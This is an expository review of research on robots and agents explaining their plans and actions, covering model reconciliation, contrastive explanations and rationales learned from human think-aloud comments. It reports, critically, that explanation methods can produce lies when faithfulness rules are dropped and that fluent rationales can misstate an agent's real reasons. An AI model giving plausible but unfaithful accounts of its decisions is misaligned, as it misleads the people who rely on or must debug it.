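Suppose the listener thinks three plans are equally likely, and that a step has the same chance of being mentioned under each plan that contains it. Mentioning a step that occurs in all three plans gives the listener no information. The gain is log₂ 1.5, or about 0.58 bits, for a step shared by the actual plan and one other. It is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, for a step that occurs only in the actual plan, which rules out the other two. The gain for a step that isn't in the actual plan is minus infinity, so the program will not choose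 a false statement over a true one.

To select *N* steps, the program tries every combination of that size, keeps the one with the highest gain and puts its steps in plan order. Choosing two steps out of nine means comparing 36 combinations. Choosing ten out of 35 would mean comparing more than 180 million, so a robot with a long plan would need a faster way to choose steps.

Persiani and Hellström tested the idea on ten people, using pictures of a simulated warehouse. In each of 12 scenarios, the robot had to collect two objects and leave by one of three doors. At each stage, the participants read one more statement and either guessed which of three goals the robot had or said they didn't know. The statements followed plan order, reverse order or the informative order. This table shows how one plan began in each order, and how much of a plan people needed on average to reach a hit ratio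 (the share of correct guesses) of about 0.85.

| Order | First three statements | Share of the plan needed |
|---|---|---|
| Plan order | Go to the central corridor; reach the warehouse doors; enter the blue warehouse | Almost all |
| Reverse order | Leave by the bottom door; go to the right corridor; reach the warehouse doors | Half |
| Informative order | Grab a red circle; grab a blue cube; leave by the bottom door | 20% |

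The plans had about nine steps, so 20% was roughly two statements. The calculated order had a clear advantage over plan order (p = 0.0014) and a less clear one over reverse order (p = 0.04). The study had only ten participants, but the explanation is simple and probably holds more widely. The last steps of a plan tend to achieve its goals, and a listener who knows the goals can work out most of the rest. In automated tests on standard planning problems, reverse order was as informative as the calculated order for the first tenth of the plan. A designer could therefore get part of the benefit by starting at the end, without estimating anyone's beliefs.

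The task favoured the informative order, though, because people had to guess the robot's goal. A robot with an explicit plan could state its goal directly, "I'm collecting a red circle and a blue cube and leaving by the bottom door." Persiani and Hellström did not compare their method with that sentence. They also assume that the listener knows how the robot works, and that the robot knows which goals the listener has in mind. Their list could confuse a listener about the sequence, since it puts leaving the building before entering either warehouse.

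Singh, Baranwal and colleagues (2020), in *Verbal explanations by collaborating robot teams*, choose what to mention by following the philosopher Paul Grice's rule that a speaker should give as much information as the listener needs and no more. A robot can also wait for a question and mention only the steps relevant to it. *Neurosymbolic Explanation Selection in Robotics* (2026) compares three ways of matching questions to steps, using 180 questions about six plans. It measures them by F1 score, which is 1 if a program finds all the relevant steps and no others. A language model scored 0.91, while a program with fixed rules about syntax and keywords scored 0.02. The facts still come from the planner's record, but the language model selects which of them the user hears.

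### Good reasons for a bad plan

Some users in the PlanVerb survey wanted to know the underlying reasons for the robots' actions, not just how one step leads to the next. *Explainable Planning* (2017) likewise distinguishes making sense of a plan from explaining why the planner made its decisions.

Causal links can't show whether a plan is good. Suppose the planner sends the parcel robot from the mail room to the office over the roof. The robot goes up to the roof so that it can come down on the other side, and it comes down so that it can reach the office. These links are as sound as those in the direct route. At its highest level of abstraction, PlanVerb would leave out the roof, because it skips intermediate places. Seegebarth and colleagues note that their proofs have a similar limit, since a step can be "necessary" in one plan and absent from another that also reaches the goal.

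The office worker who asks why the robot crossed the roof wants to know why it didn't take the corridor. As with routes, the answer requires a comparison, but people may not want a list of every step that differs. In *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2026) asked people to explain why one plan was better than another. Participants left out details and described the difference in more abstract terms.

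## Explaining why this plan and not another

When a robot explains the purpose of each step, it relies on its own description of the building, which may differ from what the listener believes. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, call such an account a "soliloquy". It can help an engineer who knows the robot's software well, but most people who meet a robot don't. Chakraborti and colleagues instead propose model reconciliation, in which a program looks for differences between the person's mental model and the robot's, and corrects the ones that make the plan look wrong.

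### Two models of the same task

A planning model is a triple M = ⟨D, I, G⟩, where D is the domain, I is the initial state and G is the goal. The domain contains the facts that can be true or false, and the actions with their costs, preconditions and effects. C(π, M) is the cost of plan π in model M, and it is infinite if the plan doesn't reach the goal. C*(M) is the lowest cost of any plan in M, and any plan with that cost is optimal.

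Model reconciliation uses two such models. M_R is the one the robot plans with, and M_H is the person's understanding of it. The robot's plan π* is optimal in M_R, but in M_H it may look wasteful or impossible. The model reconciliation problem is the tuple ⟨π*, ⟨M_R, M_H⟩⟩. An explanation is a set of corrections that turns M_H into a new model M′ such that

C(π*, M′) − C*(M′) < C(π*, M_H) − C*(M_H)

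The corrections must narrow the gap between the robot's plan and the best plan the person can see. An explanation is complete if it closes the gap, making the robot's plan optimal in M′.

The corrections must also agree with the robot's model. The program writes both models as lists of short statements, such as "move has the precondition crouched". It may only add statements from the robot's list to the person's, or delete statements from the person's list that the robot's doesn't contain, so it can't invent a blocked corridor to justify a detour. But if the robot's map wrongly shows a corridor as blocked, the program will pass on the mistake.

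### Why the robot tucked its arm

Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate this with Fetch, a mobile robot that has to carry a block from one place to another. Before it moves, it must tuck in its arm and lower its torso, or it may topple over. Its "tuck" action does both. A separate "crouch" action only lowers the torso.

Someone new to the robot may know none of this. If every action costs 1, they expect a plan that costs 3, in which the robot picks up the block, moves and puts it down. The robot's plan costs 4, because it tucks its arm before moving. The two models differ in three ways:

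- Moving requires a tucked arm.
- Moving requires a crouch.
- Tucking the arm also makes the robot crouch.

The person could learn any combination of these facts, which gives eight possible models.

| What the person learns | Cost of the cheapest plan they can see | How the robot's plan looks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | One action too long |
| Moving requires a tucked arm | 4 | Optimal |
| Moving requires a crouch | 4 | Impossible |
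| Tucking also makes the robot crouch | 3 | One action too long |
| Moving requires a tucked arm and a crouch | 5 | Impossible |
| Moving requires a tucked arm; tucking also makes the robot crouch | 4 | Optimal |
| Moving requires a crouch; tucking also makes the robot crouch | 4 | Optimal |
| All three facts | 4 | Optimal |

Telling someone only that moving requires a crouch makes a good plan look worse to them, even though the statement is true. They still think that tucking affects only the arm, so as far as they know the robot never crouched and the plan is impossible.

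A model patch explanation avoids this by listing every difference between the two models. This works when there are only a few differences, but a list of thirty is tiresome to read, and most of the items may have nothing to do with the plan.

A plan patch explanation lists only the differences that concern the actions in the plan. For Fetch, that still means all three differences. In other cases it leaves out the fact that matters, as with CoBot-2's late delivery. The blocked hallway had nothing to do with the actions in CoBot-2's new route, so a plan patch would not mention it, and the office worker would still think the hallway was quicker.

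A minimally complete explanation is the smallest set of corrections to the person's model that makes the robot's plan optimal in that model. For Fetch, the single correction "I have to tuck my arm before I can move" is enough.

This explanation can stop working, however. Suppose a colleague later mentions that the robot also has to crouch. The person now believes the robot needed both a tuck and a crouch, which would make five actions, so the four-action plan looks impossible. The one-sentence explanation was complete but not monotonic, because a monotonic explanation stays complete whatever other differences the person learns about later.

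A minimally monotonic explanation is the smallest one with this property. Chakraborti and colleagues give one with two facts, that moving requires a crouch and that tucking makes the robot crouch. Their table contains another of the same size, which replaces the first fact with the fact that moving requires a tucked arm.

These two explanations are equally good by the formal definition, but they leave the person with different mistaken beliefs. Someone who hears the published version could conclude that crouching alone would have worked just as well, since it also takes one action. If they later drove the robot themselves, they might crouch, leave the arm stretched out and tip the robot over. The definition of a complete explanation only rules out alternatives that take fewer actions, so a person can still believe that an equally short plan would work when it would fail.

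### Searching for the shortest correction

To find a minimally complete explanation, the program uses A*, a standard search method that always continues from the most promising option so far. Each option is a version of the person's model, and the most promising is the one with the fewest corrections. The search starts from M_H with no corrections. At each step, the program runs an ordinary planner on the most promising version to find an optimal plan. If the robot's plan is also optimal in that version, the search ends. Otherwise, the program adds every version with one further correction to the queue. When several versions have equally few corrections, it first tries those whose corrections affect an action in the robot's plan or in the plan the person expected.

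For Fetch, the uncorrected model fails the test because the person can see a three-action plan. The program then tries single corrections and stops at the one about the tucked arm.

The search for a minimally monotonic explanation instead starts from the robot's model and removes facts to find the largest set that the person can do without. For Fetch, the program can leave out either of the facts about moving, but not both, and it can't leave out the fact that tucking makes the robot crouch.

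Chakraborti and colleagues tested the searches on three standard planning domains, creating each "human" model by randomly deleting preconditions and effects from the planner's model. In block-stacking problems with ten differences between the models, minimally complete explanations had two or three corrections and took between 12 seconds and about two minutes to find. Minimally monotonic ones had three to five corrections and took between five and 18 minutes. In a logistics domain with only five differences, both kinds of explanation had to include four or all five corrections.

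Search time increases steeply with the number of differences, because ten differences give 1,024 possible models and each check means solving a planning problem. On one block-stacking problem, finding a minimally complete explanation took 18 seconds with three differences and nearly two hours with ten, which is too long for an operator in the middle of a mission. Chakraborti and colleagues also tried a faster test, which checks that the plan works, that it has improved or the person's expected plan has failed, and that every action has a causal link to a later one. On two logistics problems, it returned three corrections where a complete explanation needed five.

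### Human explainers and human judges

The first algorithms explained plans only to simulated listeners. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) used human participants in a follow-up with the same main title, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. In their mock rescue mission, a robot works inside a damaged building while its commander, outside, relies on a map from before the disaster. Rubble has since blocked some paths, and others may have opened.

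In one study, participants played the robot. They saw the true map, a plan and the commander's outdated map, which they corrected to show that the plan was valid and optimal. Each person explained 12 plans. Twelve participants had no other instructions and mostly marked every difference between the maps. Another ten also had to use as little information as possible, and they mostly gave minimally complete explanations. People can therefore give such explanations, but in this study they generally did so only when asked to be brief.

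Many participants added written comments, and some compared the cost of their plan with that of an alternative. Participants agreed more strongly that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient.

In the other study, 27 people played the commander. They saw the robot's route on their own map and had to decide whether it was the best possible route or merely one that worked. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost five for requesting an explanation. Most of those who asked for an explanation then answered correctly.

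This result is weaker than it looks because the correct answer with a model patch or a minimally complete explanation was always that the plan was optimal, so a person who trusted the robot would have got it right. The plan patches are a better test because, on five of the maps, they showed that the route was passable but not that it was the shortest. Participants generally noticed the difference.

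A robot can also avoid having to explain itself by doing what the person expects, which researchers call explicable planning. In this study, the robot's optimal plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections, while plans that matched the commander's map needed no corrections but had a cost of 16. Compromise plans had a cost of 8.5 and needed one correction. When the commander has time for two or three sentences, explaining the optimal plan is clearly better than taking a route with nearly three times the cost.

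### When the robot misjudges its listener

The 2017 method assumes that the robot has the person's complete model, written in PDDL like its own. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that a real robot would have to learn this model. An error in what it learns can ruin an explanation. Suppose the person already knows that Fetch has to crouch, but the robot doesn't realise that they know. It will say that moving requires a tucked arm, and the person will still think that the plan is impossible.

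A monotonic explanation would prevent this particular failure, because it works whichever of the other differences the person already knows about. It doesn't help if the person has a false belief that the robot doesn't know they have. For example, if the person thinks Fetch could push the block across the floor, neither kind of explanation will convince them that it had to tuck its arm.

In their 2020 survey, Chakraborti and colleagues describe several ways to explain a plan without an exact model of what a person believes. A program can search for an explanation that works for a whole set of possible mental models, which also lets it address several people at once. It can estimate the person's beliefs from the foil, the alternative they ask about. Or it can learn to predict whether a person will find a step understandable after hearing a particular fact, without representing their beliefs.

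Learning from people's reactions may produce explanations that satisfy users but are no longer true, as the 2020 survey points out. Chakraborti and Kambhampati, who co-wrote the survey, have shown that model reconciliation can produce lies when the rule that corrections must agree with the robot's model is deliberately dropped. The method therefore depends on that rule to be faithful. Without it, the method selects for plausibility, even though its internal workings look just as rigorous.

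The method also assumes that the person can plan as well as the machine. A complete explanation makes the robot's plan optimal in the person's model, but the person still has to work out that nothing better exists. The rescue study suggests this is hard, since participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the robot's route was already the best one on the commander's own map. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this partly to the scoring, which encouraged caution, and partly to people not being optimal planners.

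Later programs use the foil to reduce this work. They look for the simplest version of the task in which the person's alternative fails, or they identify an intermediate goal that that alternative can't reach. A person who wants the robot to use the stairs, for example, only needs to hear that it can't climb them. A study cited in the survey found that people may value two sets of corrections differently even when both are equally good by the formal definition.

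### Turning "why not?" into a new plan

If the person has a definite alternative in mind, a program can test that alternative instead of estimating their beliefs. For *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) first collected the questions that people ask. Fifteen participants watched videos of plans in three settings and asked 168 questions, of which 157 began with "why". Krarup and colleagues could put 151 of the questions into the form "Why A rather than B?". In the most common type, with 75 questions, participants asked why an action was in the plan rather than left out. In another 35, they asked why the plan used one action and not a different one at the same point.

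To answer such a question, the program turns the foil into a constraint φ and adds it to the planning model Π, which gives a restricted model, Π × φ. Any plan for the restricted model satisfies the constraint and is also valid in the original model. An ordinary planner solves the restricted model, and the user sees the old and new plans side by side, with their costs and differences. The user can then ask another question, which adds a further constraint.

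In the worked example, robots called Tom and Jerry move two pallets between six shelves. The original plan takes just over 20 minutes. Tom prepares the shelves, while Jerry delivers pallet 1 to shelf 6, picks up pallet 2 there and takes it to shelf 1. Tom passes shelf 6 early on, so a user might ask why Tom doesn't load pallet 2.

The program gives the loading action an extra effect, which records that Tom has loaded that pallet at that shelf, and makes this record part of the goal. The planner now has to include the action. In the new plan, Tom delivers pallet 2, but the whole job takes 23.5 minutes.

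The comparison shows that the user's idea adds three and a half minutes, but neither robot states the reason, so the user has to work it out from the list of actions. Only one robot can be at a shelf at a time, so when Tom returns to shelf 6 for the pallet, Jerry has to wait at the neighbouring shelf for 11 minutes before delivering pallet 1.

The planner can also satisfy a constraint in a useless way. When Krarup and colleagues asked why Tom didn't prepare shelf 4, the new plan had Tom prepare it and then carry on with the original job, but nobody used the shelf. This doesn't show that preparing shelf 4 was a bad idea, since a better planner might have found a use for it. They therefore describe a stricter constraint, under which the requested action must contribute to a goal through a chain of causal links.

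This approach is much faster than searching through the person's possible beliefs. Krarup and colleagues generated 840 restricted problems from standard planning competitions, and the planner solved all but 86 within a few minutes. For each original problem, the median increase in planning time was under four seconds. After 12 successive constraints, 20 of 30 problems were still solvable within five minutes. In one transport problem, a randomly chosen constraint led to a plan about a third shorter than the original, so this method can reveal cases where a user who asks "why not?" is right.

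Restriction doesn't require the robot to know what the user believes, but the two must share a vocabulary of actions and objects. Krarup and colleagues also designed it for users who already know the planning model. If someone who doesn't know the model asks why Fetch tucked its arm, the program forbids the action and the planner finds no plan. The person learns that tucking was unavoidable, but not that the robot might otherwise have fallen over. Krarup and colleagues leave such cases to other methods. Model reconciliation is more useful than restriction when the person lacks a fact, such as the blocked hallway in CoBot-2's case, and less useful when the person knows the facts but doubts the decision.

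The new plan doesn't reveal how the planner chose the original one either, since the planner may never have considered the alternative until the user asked. The comparison is faithful to the model and to what the planner can find in the time available, and it gives the user evidence about the original plan's quality.

### Leaving out the reasons that both options share

A foil can also shorten an explanation. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) applies this idea to belief-desire-intention agents, which are programs with beliefs about their situation, desires to fulfil, and intentions, the courses of action they have committed to. A programmer writes the available courses of action in advance as a tree of goals, subgoals and actions. At some points in the tree the agent must complete every branch, and at others it chooses one.

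In Winikoff's example, an agent can get free but poor coffee from a kitchen, better coffee from the office of a colleague called Ann, or good but expensive coffee from a shop. The kitchen requires a staff card, and the agent fetches its own. Asked why, it has six reasons:

- It wants kitchen coffee.
- It has a card of its own.
- A staff card is available.
- Ann is not in her office.
- It prefers its own card to a colleague's.
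- It prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

If the user asks why the agent fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, only two reasons remain, that the agent has its own card and that it prefers to use it. The others explain why it went to the kitchen, which it would have done with either card. The program finds the branch where the two options separate and removes the reasons that belong to earlier decisions. When the user doesn't name a foil, it keeps every reason that is relevant to at least one possible foil.

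On 1,000 randomly generated trees, the longer the full explanation was, the more the contrastive explanation shortened it. The median length of the contrastive explanation stayed roughly the same once the full one had more than ten reasons.

Winikoff then tested the explanations on people recruited online. Each participant read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone, and saw full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. After removing inattentive and inconsistent participants, Winikoff analysed 104 responses.

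On a five-point scale, median trust in the pancake robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones. For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17. Both differences were statistically significant, but contrastive explanations did not produce significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people who had seen full explanations were less confident that the machine had done the right thing than people who had seen none.

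All the participants also compared the two kinds of explanation directly. They preferred the contrastive version in two scenarios and the full version in two others, and had no clear preference in the remaining two. Much of this variation is due to the wording. When the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, the full explanation included the fact that the first side was ready. The contrastive one was only "I did this because I have a spatula." The program used tossing the pancake in the air as the alternative, but a reader may have wondered why the robot flipped it at that moment. Winikoff recommends letting users state the alternative, or foil, themselves.

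In another scenario, the drone flew towards a charging station with a low battery. The contrastive explanation was that it flew instead of charging because it had not yet reached the station, with no mention of the low battery. Few people would ask why the drone wasn't already charging. A contrastive explanation can be faithful and still fail to answer what people want to know if it compares the action with the wrong alternative.

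In both scenarios about delivering supplies, the drone's full explanation mentioned guiding a responder, which was not the task described. This error, rather than the length, may have lowered trust in the full versions. The result for the pancake robot doesn't have that problem, so shorter explanations may well have helped there.

### Asking about all possible plans

Sometimes the person is still deciding what the plan should achieve. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) deals with tasks in which no plan can satisfy every goal. A parent might want to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match, but dinner and the match are at the same time. Dinner and the match form a minimal conflict, a set of goals that no plan can achieve together, although any smaller part of the set is achievable. Dropping either goal is a minimal correction.

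A program can use these sets to answer questions about every possible plan. If the current plan includes the match and the parent asks how to find time for dinner, the answer is to cancel the match. This answer is stronger than a comparison of two plans because it holds for any plan the parent could think of.

Fouilhé and colleagues connected such a program to a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, so that users could ask questions in their own words. The language model identifies the type of question and the goals it concerns. The program computes the conflicts or corrections, and the language model puts them into ordinary sentences. It also suggests questions, because people in a pilot study had trouble thinking of any.

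In the main study, 131 people planned a family's afternoon. They had up to 15 minutes to choose among 19 goals with 224 minimal conflicts. Each goal was worth points, and participants earned a bonus for coming close to the maximum of 27. Sixty-six used the language model, while 65 chose from a fixed list of questions and received template answers.

| | Language model | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 11.4 | 22.8 |
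| Average best score | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| People who reached the maximum score | 10 of 66 | 9 of 65 |

People with the language model asked half as many questions, but a single question could lead to several requests to the explanation program. For example, they often asked whether the plan had room for any other goals, and the system answered by checking each remaining goal separately. On average, their 11.4 questions led to 41.7 requests. They therefore typed or clicked less and probably received more information. They rated the explanations as significantly more helpful, but they didn't make significantly better plans.

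Within the language-model group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher (r = 0.33), but the template group showed no such pattern. The questions may have helped, or more motivated people may have both asked more and planned better. Fouilhé and colleagues also note that they tested only one task and no professional planners. Answers were quick partly because the researchers had computed all the conflicts in advance, which a robot in a changing building could not do.

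The language model can introduce errors into an otherwise faithful answer. In a check of 100 questions, it correctly identified both the question type and the goals in 91. In most of its errors, it either asked for unnecessary clarification or treated a new question as a follow-up. In the second case, the system answered without a new calculation by the explanation program. Fouilhé and colleagues did not measure how accurately the language model reworded the conflicts and corrections that the program computed.

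## Rationales learned from people thinking aloud

The explanation methods described so far need something a program can read, such as a map, a plan or a tree of goals. A Q-learning agent has only its table of Q values, so in 2017 Ehsan and colleagues recorded people thinking aloud as they played the arcade game Frogger, then trained a neural network to produce similar comments about an agent's moves.

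People improvise reasons too, and Ehsan and colleagues thought a machine's improvised reasons could be just as useful to a non-expert. For example, someone working with a robot on a search-and-rescue mission might want a quick answer after it makes a surprising move. The researchers hoped human-like comments would also increase people's satisfaction, confidence and willingness to use such machines.

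Two years later, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, changed the name from "rationalisation" to "rationale generation". "Rationalisation" can suggest making excuses, and they wanted to signal that the person interpreting the words has the agency, not the machine producing them. The newer name is also more accurate, because the agent doesn't justify its actions; a separate program writes sentences about it. The older word has since come to name a fault, as in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026), which aims to reduce reasoning traces that merely justify an answer the model had already reached.

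### Translating moves into sentences

In Frogger, a frog has to cross a busy road and then a river, where it jumps from log to log. In the 2017 version, the frog could move up, down, left or right, or stay still. Twelve players from three continents recorded themselves playing and thinking aloud. They had the recordings transcribed and matched their comments to their moves, which produced 225 pairs.

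Many different sentences can be right for the same move, so a network's output is hard to score against a player's exact words. Ehsan and colleagues solved this by writing a grammar, a set of rules that each generate sentences like the players' comments in a particular situation. For example, a rule might apply when the frog moves up and no car is in the way.

The triple (s₁, a, s₂) determines which grammar rule applies, where s₁ is the state before the move, a is the move and s₂ is the state after it. Each state contains the frog's coordinates and the layout of the board. The researchers generated a sentence for every possible triple and set aside a fifth of each rule's examples for testing. They duplicated the remaining examples until each rule had 1,000, and blanked out 30% of the map rows to keep the network from memorising them.

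The network was an encoder-decoder, a design common in machine translation. The encoder reads the triple as a string of symbols and compresses it into a list of numbers, and the decoder turns that list into a sentence, one word at a time. An attention mechanism lets the decoder give more weight to some parts of the input than others.

The input leaves out the Q values that determined the agent's move but includes s₂, the result of the move, which the agent could not have seen when it chose. The network's rationales can therefore rely on hindsight, as people's often do.

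### Accuracy and satisfaction

A program scored each sentence from the network by comparing it with every sentence the grammar could generate. It found the closest match using BLEU, a measure of how many words and phrases two texts share, and looked up the rule that produced that match. The sentence counted as correct if the same rule had generated the test example. When several rules tied, one correct rule was enough. The program discarded sentences whose best BLEU score was below 0.7.

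Ehsan and colleagues tested the network on three maps with different densities of cars and logs. They compared it with a program that picked sentences at random and another that always used the most common rule for that map.

| Map | Network | Most common rule | Random sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% obstacles | 0.777 | 0.168 | 0.00 |
| 50% obstacles | 0.687 | 0.204 | 0.00 |
| 75% obstacles | 0.80 | 0.178 | 0.00 |

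The network had learned which kind of comment suits which situation. But the researchers had based the grammar's rules on what players said, so even a perfect score would only mean that the network had reproduced the grammar. A score of 0.80 means that about four in five sentences fitted the scene, but it does not measure how often they gave the agent's actual reason.

In a second experiment, 53 people imagined being trapped in a protective dome and depending on robots to fetch food. They watched three robots make identical moves in a redesigned version of Frogger, sometimes succeeding and sometimes failing. One robot gave the network's rationales, another only announced its moves ("I will move right"), and the third displayed utility values. For satisfaction, participants most often ranked the rationalising robot first and most often ranked the numerical robot last. The difference between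 the rationales and the announcements was statistically significant (p = 0.0059).

Participants enjoyed the rationalising robot's personality. One wrote that it "felt like a friend rather than a robot", although another thought it "talks too much". Neither of the other robots gave a reason in words, so the experiment only shows that people prefer a reason to no reason. To test whether a human-like reason serves people better than an exact one, the researchers would have needed a robot that gave its real reasons in plain English. One participant also liked being able to get into the rationalising robot's mind, but the method doesn't offer that.

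### Two thousand comments and two views of the board

For the 2019 version, Ehsan and colleagues replaced the grammar with a much larger collection of human comments. They built a version of Frogger that paused for ten seconds after each move and switched on the player's microphone. Speech recognition software transcribed the player's explanation, and the player could correct it immediately or in a review at the end. A "redo" button let players reuse a comment when they repeated a move. Sixty people provided more than 2,000 explanations, which the team used for training without further cleaning.

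The training data probably also contained transcription errors. One published rationale generated by the network for a jump refers to where "the law" goes on the screen, apparently a mistake for "the log".

In an earlier workshop paper on the same system, *Learning to Generate Natural Language Rationales for Game Playing Agents*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues give the input as 261 symbols describing the board, the frog's position, its last move and its remaining lives. The network's output vocabulary was 1,104 words.

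The researchers trained two versions of the generator. The focused-view version received only the 7-by-7 area around the frog, which was enough for a Q-learning agent to play well. The complete-view version received the whole board, and during its training the researchers replaced a fifth of the squares with dummy values to make it less likely to learn accidental patterns. For the same move to the right, the focused version's rationale was about cars to the left and in front, while the complete version's was that the frog wanted to be "more centered" and have more time to react to cars from either side.

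In the first study, 128 people watched five moves, each accompanied by three rationales: one from the network, one chosen at random from the players' comments, and the human comment that three researchers had agreed was best. Half the participants saw focused-view rationales and half saw complete-view ones. They rated how much each rationale made them confident in the character, looked human-made, justified the move and helped them understand it.

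The network's rationales scored well above the random comments on all four questions, and below the best human ones. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that random comments are a low standard, so beating them shows only that the network's rationales are not nonsense. The complete-view rationales were rated higher than the focused-view ones, but according to the workshop paper, such a comparison between separate groups is only suggestive.

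In the second study, another 65 people compared the two versions directly. The published counts, which cover 63 of them, show a clear preference for rationales based on the whole board.

| Question | Focused view | Complete view |
|---|---|---|
| Which makes you more confident in the agent's ability? | 15 | 48 |
| Which would you want after a robot makes a mistake? | 17 | 46 |
| Which would you want after an unexpected action? | 18 | 45 |

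Both robots made the same moves, but many participants thought that the one with the complete-view rationales planned further ahead. One thought that the other robot "thinks more simply and is prone to mistakes". Some also wanted to use the rationales for repairs, including one who preferred the complete view because it would make it possible to "fix a problem within that reasoning". Such repairs would only work if the rationales described the robot's actual reasoning.

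### Whose reasons were they?

The studies could not test this. Ehsan and colleagues fed recorded human moves into the generator and asked people to rate the resulting sentences, so there was no agent's decision for the rationales to match. If anything, the complete view was the more suitable input, since the people who made those moves had seen the whole board.

The complete-view generator is less suitable for an agent that sees only 49 squares. Looking back on the project in *Human-centered Explainable AI*, Ehsan and Riedl (2020) note that this generator can use information that the algorithm isn't considering. If a truck is five squares to the frog's left, it is outside the agent's window, which extends only three squares in each direction, so the agent would choose the same move if the truck vanished. The generator could still produce the explanation that the frog moved to keep clear of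 the truck, and someone who believed this would expect the agent to avoid distant trucks. Yet participants preferred this version by more than three to one when asked about confidence.

The focused view shows which squares the agent can see but not how it chooses between moves, so Ehsan and Riedl's claim that it accurately reflects what the agent is considering is only partly true. If one agent moves up because of its learned values, and another moves up from the same position by picking at random, the generator receives the same input for both. It could produce the same rationale for either move, such as that the path ahead was clear.

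The long-term planning that participants admired did not necessarily come from an agent. A Q-learning agent's Q values take future rewards into account, but the agent doesn't work out a sequence of moves and then follow it, even though the rationales can suggest that it does.

The basic difficulty is that many reasons fit the same action. *Recon* (2026), a paper on modelling users, defines rationalisation as an explanation produced from a situation and the action already taken. In its example, someone orders orange juice. "I was feeling thirsty" and "I like orange juice" both fit the order, but only the second explains why the person didn't choose water.

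Even players' own comments are an incomplete record of their thinking. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) recorded 64 people thinking aloud while they played ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games with no instructions. Participants left some changes in their thinking unspoken, and sometimes responded to an insight with only an exclamation. Their actions alone were also ambiguous. A player who keeps pushing an object may be experimenting, carrying out a solution or acting on a mistaken belief.

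Liu and colleagues also compared these players with AI agents based on language models. They found rough descriptions, which leave out details such as exact timing, in 50% of the successful human records and 14.3% of the successful AI records they examined. In one game, a person described an enemy as following the player's path, while an AI agent recorded a patrolling enemy's route as five coordinates with a repeating cycle of eight moves. The agents' written records may not fully reflect their processing either, but they suggest that a generator trained on human comments could give an agent the wrong kind of reasons.

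### A defence with limits

In both 2017 and 2019, Ehsan and colleagues said they were not claiming that their rationales were literally accurate, and they recommended supplementing them with other methods where necessary. This defence works well for the workshop paper, which is about characters in computer games. A believable comment from a computer-controlled teammate can make a game more enjoyable even if it is inaccurate, and the player doesn't have to fix the teammate's faults.

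The same papers also claim that rationales give some insight into why an agent acted, which is harder to defend. A rationale can point out a car that the viewer had missed, and if the agent plays sensibly, that car may well have affected its move. But people most need an explanation when an agent behaves strangely, which is when a reason based on normal human play is least likely to be right. Supplementing the rationale with another method helps only if the user realises that it is needed, and the rationale's fluent wording does not show when it is wrong.

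Wang (2026) argues in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* that good plausibility ratings are evidence that a system can generate rationales. To show that it explains decisions, researchers must also rule out simpler alternatives, such as a narrator that is told the outcome and writes a suitable reason for it. Wang writes about language models that explain human decisions, but the argument also applies here. Researchers can't rule out this alternative for the Frogger generator, because it is such a narrator.

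Wang also cites evidence that people can give convincing reasons for their choices even when an experimenter has secretly altered the outcome. This evidence supports the original observation that people rationalise, but it is a poor reason to make a machine do the same if someone may have to debug it.

### Later work on misleading explanations

The originators of the method later became more cautious about persuasive explanations in general. In 2020, Ehsan and Riedl asked whether designers should always encourage users to accept what a system tells them, or sometimes encourage reasonable scepticism. In *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021), they used the term "explainability pitfalls" for explanations that mislead people without anyone intending it. They distinguish these from "dark patterns", which are deliberately deceptive, but warn that a dishonest designer could exploit a known pitfall.

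Their example comes from a new version of the three-robot experiment, which *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) reports in full. This time a trained Q-learning agent supplied the moves. Ninety-six students taking an AI course and 83 people with no background in AI or programming ranked the robots on confidence, intelligence, understandability, friendliness and how willing they were to give each robot a second chance.

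The AI students ranked the rationales significantly above the plain announcements on all five measures. The people without an AI background did so only on friendliness. This is a serious problem for the original argument, because rationales were supposed to especially help non-experts. *Explain yourself! Effects of Explanations in Human-Robot Interaction* (Ambsdorf, Munir and colleagues, 2022) raises similar doubts. It compared a simulated robot that explained its moves in a board game with one that only announced them. The explanations made the robot seem more lively and human-like, but no more competent or intelligent.

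The numerical robot in the three-robot experiment displayed the agent's real Q values without labels. The pitfall was that people in both groups took these numbers as a sign of intelligence. The AI students found this robot harder to understand than the one that announced its moves, but ranked it as more intelligent. Many also thought the numbers would help them debug it, although Q values can show only which action the agent rates highest, not why.

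Accurate information can therefore mislead people who cannot interpret it. Ehsan and Riedl suggest prompting users with "what if" questions so that they think about an explanation before accepting it. They focus on the numbers and do not examine the rationales in the same way, although a rationale about a truck outside the agent's view seems an equally good example of a pitfall.

### Reading the policy instead of the players

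Language models already write well, so developers of newer systems can get fluent sentences without collecting thousands of comments from people. They can concentrate instead on giving the model better information about the agent. *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (2023) does this with a surrogate model, a simple, readable model that imitates a complex one. The program records the agent's choices in many situations and fits a decision tree to them. To explain an action, it finds the current state's path through the tree and passes it to a language model, which puts it into words.

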